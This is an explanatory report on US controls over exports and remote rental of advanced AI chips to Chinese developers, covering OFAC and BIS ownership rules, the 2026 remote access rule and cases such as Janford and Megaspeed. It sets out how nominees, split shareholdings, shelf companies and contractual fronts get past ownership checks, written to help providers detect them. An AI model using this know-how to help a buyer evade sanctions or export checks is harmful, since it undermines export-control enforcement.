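In an earlier plan, from January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers check the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal carried out President Donald Trump's January 2021 order on foreign hackers who rent American servers and President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on artificial intelligence.

Each US provider, and any foreign firm that resold its services, would have had to collect a customer's name, address, contact details, IP addresses and source of payment, and verify the identities of the customer and its beneficial owners. A beneficial owner was any individual who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. This definition is closer to the one in the Corporate Transparency Act than to the one on a bank's form.

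No individual owns 25 percent of X, so X would have named only the people who control it. Founder F would have been one of them only if F had enough influence over X through D and H. The provider might have learned more from the question about payment, at least if D paid the bill itself.

Providers would also have had to tell Commerce if a foreign person's order could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. Their reports would have included, among other things, how many operations the training run would take and when it would start and finish.

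The comment period closed at the end of April 2024, and Commerce seems never to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. The 2021 order, which was the basis for the identity checks, remained in effect.

Even a final rule would not have covered a Singapore data-center company that had no American parent and didn't resell an American firm's services. BIS's later rules cover such a company through its hardware. US export rules apply to advanced chips worldwide because American technology is used to design and make them.

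### The Affiliates Rule

BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule in September 2025. If parties on the Entity List together own at least 50 percent of a foreign company, directly or indirectly, exporters need the same licences to supply that company as to supply those owners. The rule also counts stakes held by parties on the Military End-User List, which covers foreign companies that BIS links to armed forces, and by certain persons whom OFAC has blocked.

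BIS also adopted OFAC's way of counting ownership. If D were on the Entity List, the BIS rule would cover both H and X, but it would cover neither if D held only 49 percent of H. The two rules differ in other respects.

| | OFAC's 50 Percent Rule | BIS's Affiliates Rule (suspended) |
|---|---|---|
| Owners whose stakes count | All blocked persons | Parties on two BIS lists and some blocked persons |
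| Effect on the company | US persons must freeze its property and may not deal with it | Exporters need a licence to send it controlled goods |
| Who must comply | Mainly US persons | Anyone, anywhere, who ships goods subject to US export rules |
| Owners under different restrictions | Any blocked owner has the same effect | The strictest owner's restrictions apply |
| Listed owner with an unknown share | No special rule | The exporter must find out the share or seek a licence |
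| Relief without a change of owners | An OFAC licence, or the owner's removal from the list | The same kinds of relief, or a request that BIS exclude the company |

The row on unknown shares matters most for a customer like X. The Affiliates Rule added Red Flag 29 to BIS's list of "red flags", warning signs that an exporter must resolve before shipping. Under Red Flag 29, an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a foreign company must find out how much. If it can't, it needs a licence unless a licence exception covers the sale. Under OFAC's rule, a US firm in the same position can go ahead at its own risk.

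Suppose H tells a chip exporter that D is a shareholder but won't say how large D's stake is. The exporter must then apply for a licence, and BIS decides whether to allow the export. If H refuses to name any shareholder, Red Flag 29 doesn't apply, because the exporter doesn't know of a listed owner. This gives H a reason to withhold D's name as well as the size of its stake. Evasiveness by a buyer is an older red flag on the same list, but it gives the exporter more room to judge whether the answers are good enough.

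The rule also treats a significant minority stake held by a listed party, or directors shared with one, as a sign that the buyer may pass goods on. If D sold one percentage point of H, the automatic licence requirement would therefore end, but the exporter would still have reason to ask questions. This seems a reasonable way to make the 50 percent threshold less abrupt, though it brings back some of the uncertainty that a fixed threshold was supposed to remove.

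The Affiliates Rule applied for only six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, shortly after the United States and China agreed a trade truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027. BIS gave no reason for the extension and put off considering public comments on the rule until a future rulemaking. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return in its original form when the suspension ends. Until then, as before the rule, a company's place on the Entity List does not extend to its unlisted subsidiaries.

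Even if the Affiliates Rule were in force, it probably wouldn't determine whether a provider could accept X's order, because X wants to rent chips and has no plan to import any. A provider that lets X log in to machines the provider already owns doesn't ship anything to X, so BIS's old position on cloud computing would not have restricted the order.

### How the remote access rule reaches rented chips

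The remote access rule gets around that position by regulating how someone uses the hardware, under a new § 744.24, without declaring that renting out a chip is an export. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the old position survives in a much narrower form.

A party needs a licence to export advanced chips, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will supply a large volume of computing power to or for a company headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China (which here includes Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. The requirement also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS decides on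 applications case by case.

When chips are shipped, the duty to get a licence falls on the seller or whoever else sends the hardware. It can later fall on the data center, because export law treats a change in an item's use as a transfer, even if the item never leaves its rack. Suppose a Malaysian data center bought its chips to serve a Japanese bank, and the bank leaves. If the data center wants to rent those chips to a large Chinese developer, it needs a licence of its own. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this holds even if the party holding the chips took no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the requirement, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content doesn't apply.

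The rule appears not to cover data centers inside the United States. Their chips never leave the country, and BIS uses "in-country transfer" to mean a transfer within a foreign country. D could perhaps still rent chips in Virginia, as long as it was not on OFAC's list. That would be a strange result for a rule meant to keep American computing power from Chinese developers, although the US government has other ways to pressure a provider in Virginia.

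### What a data center has to know

BIS's regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A provider that sees H in X's share register and decides not to ask about H's owners would have trouble arguing that it lacked knowledge. If it asked, checked the answer against H's records and was deceived by a good forgery, it probably would not have had knowledge, but OFAC could still hold it liable.

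The rule also requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, covering any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted places. This duty is wider than the licence requirement. A Shanghai fund's 3 percent stake in a customer wouldn't by itself make a licence necessary, because the fund isn't the customer's ultimate parent, but the data center is supposed to look into it. Individuals count as well as companies, so a data center that traced X's chain would have to consider F if F lived in China.

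Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that all data centers in Singapore will have to audit their clients' ownership to make sure that no client is a shell or subsidiary of a restricted parent. Public records often won't be enough, so data centers will have to rely mainly on their contracts with clients.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set conditions for licences to export advanced chips. It asked applicants to show that the company receiving the hardware would screen its users and prevent unauthorised parties from logging in remotely. It also required an independent laboratory to test every shipment to confirm that the chips matched the application. A laboratory can measure a chip in an afternoon, but nobody has a comparable test for a customer's ownership chart.

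The rules don't require a licence for computing that runs commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat. Garekar names the local operations of TikTok and the Singapore company Sea as likely beneficiaries.

Because of the exemption, ownership alone doesn't determine whether a licence is needed. ByteDance recommends videos on TikTok and also trains large language models, and it could use the same kind of chips for both. A data center operator relying on the exemption would need some evidence of what the chips were doing and would have to notice if ByteDance switched them from one use to the other.

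Data centers that were already supplying large volumes of computing to restricted companies before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS says those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The grace period wouldn't cover a provider that took X's order today.

### How much computing the threshold allows

The rule applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP measures a chip's speed: its operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to

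990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP.

The threshold is therefore equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

With Nvidia's newer B200, at roughly 36,000 TPP, about 330 chips would reach it.

To see what a cluster of that size can train, divide the threshold by 16. The result is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17, in 16-bit arithmetic. If a training job makes use of 40 percent of that speed, the cluster performs 3 × 10^17 useful operations per second, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes

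10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 386 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the size of X's, would take more than ten years. In 8-bit arithmetic an H100 works about twice as fast for the same TPP, so a job that ran equally efficiently would need half the time.

A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic has 16,000 TPP, so X's order of 32,000 chips has 512 million TPP, about 43 times the threshold. A developer using a single site could not stay below the threshold and still finish X's run this decade.

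The rule can miss smaller runs because TPP measures speed, not how long a customer keeps the chips. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s indefinitely without triggering the rule and finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 14 months. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more computing than that poses systemic risk. By the largest developers' standards, a model from the 14-month run would be small and, by the time it was finished, out of date.

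The rule counts capacity at one data center or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites with 500 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. Capacity that a developer rents from several unconnected operators is harder to add up, because no single operator sees the total.

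It also matters whether several restricted customers count together toward the limit. Ten unrelated Chinese firms with 100 H100s each are individually far below it, but their combined use is above it. BIS's explanation of the rule leaves this unclear, since it refers in one place to computing for "an entity" and in another to computing for "companies". A cautious operator would add the customers' use together. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing for restricted customers separate from the rest. It regards the threshold and the method of aggregation as key subjects for public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

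### Company X and a parent in China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was using the headquarters test before it turned to rented computing. It used nearly the same wording in an earlier licence exception for advanced chips, and exporters already needed a licence to send such chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company itself was. A test based on where companies are registered would have missed most of the obvious targets, including Alibaba and Tencent, whose top companies are registered in the Cayman Islands although both groups run their businesses from China.

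A company meets the test if either it or its parent is headquartered in a covered country. Both a German carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary and a Shanghai group's Singapore subsidiary therefore meet it.

Suppose D has its headquarters in Shanghai, while managers in Singapore run H and X. This rule matters even if D is not on any list. X's own headquarters are in Singapore, at least if its managers really make the decisions. If they only carry out instructions from Shanghai, BIS might argue that X's true headquarters are there.

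Whether D is X's ultimate parent is harder to say. A parent is ordinarily a company that controls another. D has no majority in H, and H has none in X, but each can usually get the decisions it wants. The provider's lawyers could reasonably conclude either way, whereas OFAC's count would give them a definite answer. However, the headquarters test has no threshold at 50 percent, so D's sale of one percentage point of H would barely affect the argument.

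The test can also miss a company in the middle of a chain. If F holds the shares in D through a personal company in Dubai, and every stake below that company is a clear majority, the Dubai company is X's ultimate parent. Neither it nor X has its headquarters in China, but D, which sits between them, does. BIS could respond that a personal holding company has its headquarters wherever F works. The data center's inquiries into indirect ownership should at least reveal D.

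The words "to or for" let BIS avoid these puzzles. If X is going to train a model and hand the weights to D, the computing is for D, and the provider needs a licence because D is headquartered in Shanghai. This would be true even if D sold all its shares in H. Of the ownership and identity rules that apply to X, this phrase comes closest to testing who the developer is. But the provider has to know about the arrangement, or at least be aware that it is highly probable, and share registers don't record who will receive a model's weights.

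### A company that has left China

Company M, another invented firm, began in Beijing and moved to Singapore in 2025. Its founders and senior managers now live in Singapore, and its ultimate parent company is also based there. On a plain reading, a data center doesn't need a § 744.24 licence to serve M, because the test depends on where a company is headquartered, regardless of where it was founded or what passports its founders hold.

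Suppose, though, that half of M's engineers stayed in China and work for a subsidiary headquartered in Beijing. Computing that M buys for the subsidiary could then need a licence. The data center's operator would have to know how M divides work between itself and the subsidiary, and M may not have thought about its work that way.

Moving a company's headquarters doesn't necessarily end a government's influence over it. Manus, an AI start-up whose founders began in China and moved the business to Singapore, agreed to sell itself to Meta. *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) reports that China blocked the purchase in April 2026 and, less than two months later, announced outbound investment rules to restrict such deals. A test based on headquarters would have treated Manus as a Singapore company, even though Beijing could evidently still decide who could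 own it.

BIS has no obvious way to handle this. A test of where a company was founded would catch people who left China to get away from its government, and a test of founders' nationality would be worse. Counting staff in China would at least measure something relevant, but many American technology companies have engineers there too. The duty to examine control may be the best available option, if data center operators take it seriously.

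M would face a different obstacle if it bought chips to install in Singapore. The same November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion in those countries higher than normal. The rule exempts buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided that someone files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

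### Objections to the remote access rule

The exemption for American buyers has drawn complaints in Southeast Asia. Garekar describes a two-tier market in Singapore, where local and other non-US operators face strict licensing while Amazon, Microsoft and Google have an easier path. Garekar also warns that the crackdown could end the region's data-center boom. Experts in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) see a risk to the region's reputation and AI plans, though the article also presents the rule as a chance to toughen oversight.

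The complaint is fair for buying chips but weaker for renting them out, because § 744.24 applies to data centers abroad regardless of who owns them. An Amazon site in Singapore can import chips more easily than a local rival, but it would need a licence on the same terms as the rival before renting 32,000 of them to a Chinese developer.

Singapore's ministries replied that they were studying the measure and talking to US authorities about trusted access for Singapore companies. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's statement that Singapore does not condone companies that use their association with it to get around other countries' laws. Such governments have a reason to cooperate, because BIS can add countries to the list of five and has threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements.

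Lawyers have objected to BIS's account of whether earlier data centers serving Chinese companies were legal. Morrison Foerster finds that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" on this point. BIS presents its new control as a logical extension of the existing ones. But an operator that had read the agency's 2009 and 2014 opinions had good grounds to believe that renting out computing was lawful, and Garekar states flatly that it was not illegal before the rule. If BIS tried to punish operators for renting out computing before the rule, the opinions would be an obvious defence.

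Another complaint concerns who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who said they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. Authorship doesn't affect whether the rule is sound, but BIS staff may have to interpret words they didn't choose when they decide what counts as a linked data center or an ultimate parent.

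The rule has strong support in Congress. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, called it an important step towards closing gaps that China had used for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Supporters can also defend the low threshold, which covers far more than the largest training runs. BIS wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them, and a company can serve a great many users with 760 chips.

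### Anthropic's ownership policy

A company can also adopt its own ownership test. In September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, barred companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions where it doesn't offer its services, such as China. The ban applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude's answers to train rival models.

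The policy covers access to finished models, not rented chips, but its ownership test can be applied to X. D owns half of H, and H owns half of X. Neither stake is more than 50 percent, so X passes the numerical test whether one counts tier by tier or multiplies the stakes. If each stake were one percentage point larger, X would fail under OFAC's method of counting but still pass under multiplication, which would give D about 26 percent of X. Anthropic also described the ban more generally, as covering companies whose ownership puts them under control from an unsupported region, and it could rely on that wording to refuse X.

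A private company can use a vaguer ownership test than a regulator can. Anthropic can refuse a customer on suspicion, without proving who owns it, and a customer refused by mistake can go elsewhere. But because Anthropic is a private company, its policy binds nobody else. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that both companies had confirmed supplying advanced AI to Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. A wholly owned unit of Alibaba would fail Anthropic's test. It would also meet the headquarters test in § 744.24, so a data center abroad would now need a licence to rent it a large cluster. It is less clear whether selling such a customer the answers of a finished model could ever amount to "indirect access" to computing power, since the seller, not the customer, runs the chips.

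## How front companies and nominees hide the real customer

Company X has answered every question truthfully so far. A developer that expects a refusal could order through a customer that lies about its owners, or through one whose truthful answers never lead to the developer. Most of these methods have long been used in money laundering. Each gets past a particular check, so when a customer passes its checks, the provider should know which methods those checks could not have caught.

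### The check that each method defeats

Any ownership threshold gives owners a reason to split their shares. The FATF–Egmont Group study, drawing on 106 cases, lists as a warning sign several shareholders who each hold slightly less than the stake that would trigger closer checks. OFAC counters this by adding stakes together, but that works only if someone knows which stakes to add. X has at least six small investors besides H. If D had secretly supplied all their money and told them how to vote, D would own half of X through them, and X would be blocked even if D had sold every share in H. X's share register would look the same as if those investors were independent. An investigator would therefore ask where each investor's money came from, whether several of them share an address or a lawyer, and whether they have ever voted differently from one another.

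Nominees such as Ms Lim pass identity checks because their passports are genuine. The nominees in the study were often relatives or friends of the owner, and only some were professionals. A relative or friend may have too little income to explain the shares in their name and may know little about the business. A professional nominee's name turns up in the records of many unrelated companies.

In most cases in the FATF–Egmont Group study, the hidden owner combined intermediaries with some direct control, and in only a few cases the owner relied on indirect control alone. People seem reluctant to hand valuable property to a nominee and never check on it, so there is usually an instruction, a payment or a meeting for investigators to find, as there was in the cases involving Suleiman Kerimov.

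A trust makes it hard to tell who owns the shares. The trustee holds them, the beneficiaries may receive the profits, and the settlor supplied the assets. A bank's form may name only the trustee, so investigators compare the settlor's known wealth with what went into the trust and ask how the beneficiaries are related to the settlor.

OFAC's rule applies through any number of ownership tiers, but extra companies in several countries make it hard to apply. The person reviewing an order may have a week to decide and must get records from a different office for each tier. Police can ask foreign governments for evidence, but the answers can take months. A cloud provider can't make such requests, but unlike the police, it can refuse to reserve chips until the customer produces the records.

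A *shelf company* is a company that someone registers and leaves dormant, sometimes for years, until a buyer needs it. It defeats checks on a company's age. A provider that turns away firms less than two years old would accept a ten-year-old company that did nothing for the first nine. The study's warning sign is a long quiet period followed by a sudden, unexplained rise in activity.

No ownership test can identify a developer that has a real business act for it under a contract, because the developer owns no part of the business and the ownership chart is true and complete. The evidence is in the money and the agreements. The study's signs include a loan from someone other than a bank with no commercial reason for it, incoming and outgoing payments of nearly the same size, and contract terms that make no business sense for one side.

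Professional advisers are a weak safeguard. Most of the 106 schemes involved a lawyer, an accountant or a company-services firm, and the study judged about half of these intermediaries complicit. Only four noticed something suspicious and reported it. This sample can't show how often advisers stop a scheme, because a client whom a lawyer turned away may never have become a case. But it suggests a provider shouldn't rely on a lawyer's letter about X's ownership without seeing the supporting records.

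### The shell-company experiments

*Global Shell Games* (Sharman 2014) cites a count by the Stolen Asset Recovery Initiative, a joint program of the World Bank and the United Nations. Of 213 cases of large-scale corruption, 150 (70 percent) involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts, which laundered $56.4 billion. Because the count includes only known corruption cases, a provider can't use it to estimate how likely an unfamiliar shell company is to belong to a corrupt official.

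Jason Sharman, a political scientist, had also tested how easily a stranger can get such a company. For *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies*, he approached 54 company-services firms in 22 countries and tried to set up companies, and bank accounts for them, without proving his identity. He then repeated the test on a much larger scale with Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson.

Posing as 21 invented consultants, the three researchers emailed firms that form and sell companies. Each email requested a confidential company and asked what identity documents the firm would need. The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email to different firms, so any large difference in the answers would be due to the wording or the supposed sender. Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* counts 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 180 countries. Other accounts give slightly different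 totals.

FATF's standards required firms to be able to trace a company to its real owner. The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if the firm asked for a certified copy of a photo identity document. In 48 percent of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for no identity document at all.

In the corruption version, the consultant came from a country known for corruption and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of one of four countries associated with terrorism and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. The comparison group received emails from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption. The percentages in the table are shares of all emails of each kind, including unanswered ones.

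| Version of the email | Outside the US: company offered without photo ID | Outside the US: no reply | US: company offered without photo ID | US: no reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk customer | 8.7% | 44.9% | 11.1% | 72.6% |
| Signs of corruption | 8.9% | 53.6% | 10.1% | 78.2% |
| Signs of terrorism | 5.4% | 58.1% | 5.7% | 82.2% |

Signs of corruption hardly changed the share of firms willing to sell an anonymous company, but signs of terrorism cut it by more than a third abroad and by about half in the United States. Much of that drop came from firms that didn't reply. Among foreign firms that did offer a company, 17 percent didn't ask for photo ID when the customer showed signs of terrorism, compared with 20 percent for the low-risk customer. Some firms may have ignored the suspicious email out of caution, but the researchers could not tell whether they were cautious or just too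 busy to reply. The terrorism version also relied on the customer's nationality and charity job, so some firms may have acted more on prejudice than on evidence.

When the consultant offered foreign firms a premium for confidentiality, the share willing to provide a company without requiring photo ID fell from 8.7 to 6.0 percent. The offer itself may have looked suspicious.

Contrary to what many people would expect, an untraceable company was about three times as hard to get in a tax haven as in a wealthy developed country. Only 9 of the 1,722 US firms asked for proper identification. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, used data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries and likewise found that firms in OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy, were less compliant than firms elsewhere. Sharman adds that there was almost no link between a country's FATF rating and how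 its firms behaved. A provider that investigated a customer from the British Virgin Islands but accepted one from Delaware without checks would probably have its priorities wrong.

Rules on company ownership became stricter over the following decade, so the researchers tried again in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 more approaches. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports early results in which compliance did not improve and may have declined. That round came before Britain's identity checks and the short-lived American ownership registry, so it can't show whether those worked.

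In the experiments, the researchers asked firms for offers and compared the documents they wanted. A firm passed if it asked for a certified passport, which a nominee could have sent. The share of firms that would unknowingly have sold a company to a hidden owner must therefore be higher than the share that failed.

### A property company that bought chips

On November 20, 2025, the US Justice Department announced charges against four men over exports of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors allege that two of them owned Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never took part in a property deal, and used it as a front to buy chips. The indictment describes two completed exports totaling 400 A100 chips and two more that law enforcement stopped. Prosecutors also allege that the group lied about where the goods were going and received $3.89 million in transfers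 from China.

None of the ownership tests would have stopped a sale to Janford. Its owners were not on any list, so neither OFAC's rule nor BIS's Affiliates Rule would have applied. Its office was in Tampa, and it had no parent company in China. An honest entry in the federal ownership registry would have named the two men, but a seller who searched the lists for them would have found nothing. The exports were illegal because of their destination, regardless of who owned the buyer.

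Janford's line of business stood out. A supplier could have asked why an estate agency wanted AI chips, and the FATF–Egmont Group's warning signs include a company whose name suggests services it doesn't provide. The transfers from China were another clue, though Janford's bank could see them more easily than its suppliers could.

The case is small beside X's order. An A100 performs about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed for X, 400 of them perform

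400 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10^16 useful operations per second,

and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take them about 63 years. A company with no real business may be able to buy chips by the hundred. That doesn't mean it could persuade a cloud provider to reserve 32,000.

### INF Tech and the open rental

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a deal in which a Chinese developer got the use of some 2,300 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers, for about $100 million, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Indosat installed them in a data center in Jakarta for a customer, INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. In order, the chain was:

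Nvidia → Aivres → Indosat → INF Tech

The first two arrows are hardware sales, and the last is a rental. INF Tech told the newspaper that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export rules.

The Chinese server company Inspur, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2023, owned about a third of Aivres. That is below the Affiliates Rule's 50 percent threshold, and the rule covers foreign companies, while Aivres is American. Inspur's stake was also on the seller's side and had no bearing on who would train a model with the chips.

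The headquarters test for chip exports applied to the company receiving the hardware, which was Indosat, in Jakarta. INF Tech, headquartered in Shanghai, received only access to the machines, and BIS did not yet regulate such access. On the *Journal*'s account, nobody needed a nominee or a shell company. The rental would have been lawful even if a compliance officer at Indosat had known that INF Tech was the customer.

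This makes the case quite different from Janford's, even though both ended with a Chinese user of restricted chips. Better identity checks could have helped a supplier of Janford. For INF Tech, the information was available and the law gave nobody a duty to act on it. Only the remote access rule changed that. Using the figure of roughly 36,000 TPP per chip given earlier for the B200, the racks come to

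32 × 72 × 36,000 ≈ 83 million TPP,

or about seven times the new threshold. A data center abroad that took on the same customer today would need a licence.

If a customer like INF Tech now expected BIS to refuse, it would have a reason to hide its identity, which it didn't have in 2024. Some of the demand that companies used to meet through open rentals may therefore move to fronts, but evidence from before November 2026 can't show how much.

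### Megaspeed's ownership history

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud firm that BIS put on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, is harder to classify. Reports about it mix accusations of smuggling with descriptions of a rental business that was probably legal, and its ownership has changed more than once.

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne. CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026), says it went from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips within three years. Alice Huang, a businesswoman, later controlled the company, and in late 2023 she transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, another Singapore company. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner in November 2023.

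A dormant company that suddenly spends billions fits one of the FATF–Egmont warning signs almost exactly. This isn't proof, because the AI boom gave many companies new lines of business. Some well-known American cloud firms, for example, began by mining cryptocurrency. But the spending should have prompted questions about where the money came from.

The ownership changes matter for the headquarters test, which BIS has applied to exports of advanced chips since late 2023. As a subsidiary of a gaming company based in China, Megaspeed would have met that test. Under Alice Huang, it had an individual owner and perhaps no parent company. Her Chinese citizenship wouldn't have changed the test's result. Under Swiftdata, its parent is in Singapore, so a seller would need to know who owns Swiftdata.

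Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to trace a network of companies that connects Megaspeed to past investment by the Chinese state. That connection is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish who owned or controlled Megaspeed when it bought the chips.

Liang (2026), in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, found that an interior design firm had worked for years in the unit Swiftdata gave as its registered office. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026) says that reporters saw no staff behind the locked doors of Megaspeed's own office, and that the Thai company's address was a two-desk room in a coworking space. EconoTimes' *Megaspeed Filings List Australian Newsagent as Kai Kang’s Home Address* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the US and Australian affiliates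 have the same sole officer, a 29-year-old whose home address in the filings is a shop.

A seller can easily check an address, but these findings are weaker evidence than they seem. Many honest companies register at an agent's office, and some people do live above shops. Swiftdata moved to the design firm's address only in April 2026, and reporters visited the offices after the scandal broke, so neither the move nor the visits could have warned Nvidia in 2023.

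### Megaspeed's chips and its Chinese customer

Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips and arranged nearly $12 billion in orders for chips destined for Chinese companies. The article also cites a Politico report that Megaspeed has been accused of using subsidiaries to help move hundreds of thousands of advanced processors into China.

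At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the $4 billion in purchases would cover about 130,000 chips and the $12 billion in orders about 400,000. "Hundreds of thousands" therefore fits the orders better, but the ordered chips may not all have been delivered. "Destined for Chinese companies" could mean chips that physically went to China, or chips in Malaysia that Chinese companies used over the internet. Before November 2026, only the first generally needed a licence.

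One large customer known by name is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. It paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, a person familiar with the deal told Reuters. In return, it took security over some of their assets. The *Financial Times* reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged its entire business to Apex. Speedmatrix had assets of about 8.8 billion ringgit ($2 billion) at the end of 2024.

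If much of the prepayment went to Megaspeed, its customer may have financed a good part of its hardware. Reuters's source said such prepayments are common between data centers and their customers, and they make sense, since a data center has to buy chips before it can rent them out. But because a pledge isn't a shareholding, the arrangement could give Apex a claim on everything Speedmatrix owned while OFAC and BIS would both count Apex's ownership of Speedmatrix as zero. OFAC could still treat the pledge as an interest in property if Apex were a blocked person, but Apex isn't one.

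Apex meets the headquarters test in the remote access rule because it is a unit of Alibaba, and no one would have to look behind a nominee to find that out. The same deal in 2024 looks much like INF Tech's open rental, but far larger.

### Investigations and answers

US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 they inspected the company in Singapore with local authorities and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce departments. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. According to AsiaOne, nobody has found that Megaspeed violated the rules.

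Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over six months had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has said that the claims of diversion were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", which is hard to reconcile with a "no sell" list, unless the list was a precaution. By November 2026 Megaspeed was itself investigating whether it had complied with export controls. An inspector who counts chips in a Malaysian data center can show that they haven't gone to China, but can't tell from the count who uses them.

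US officials suspect that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, and China denies it. Singapore's authorities said they had not investigated her for espionage. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026) reports Singapore's view that she had played down her role in the company. That disagreement about her role matters more to an investigator than her formal title, because a person can transfer shares and resign a post without giving up control. The public share register couldn't have shown whether she kept any control after 2023.

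Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed and six people linked to it since February 2025. Singapore's case concerns possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, so it may be simpler than the American one. If a buyer lied to a supplier about who would use the machines, the lie could be an offence even if the rental was lawful and the share register was correct. Singapore said in November 2026 that it had received only "limited" help from the United States after repeated requests.

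### What the Entity List reached

The BIS listing covers seven companies: Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, Apex, and four others in Malaysia and Thailand. Exporters now need a licence to send them any goods covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default. The companies were the first additions to the list since October 2025.

BIS said it listed the companies because of a significant risk that they would divert advanced computing goods to unauthorised users. 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026), a Japanese news report, points out that the rule describes no ownership links between the seven and no specific diversion, but it found some connections in their addresses. Two of the Malaysian companies, PT Megaspeed International and Speedmatrix, list the same three addresses. A third, MSFusion, lists the unit next to theirs in a Johor shopping complex.

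Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake, said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to use every legal avenue. The listing doesn't cover Alibaba, because restrictions on a subsidiary don't extend to its parent.

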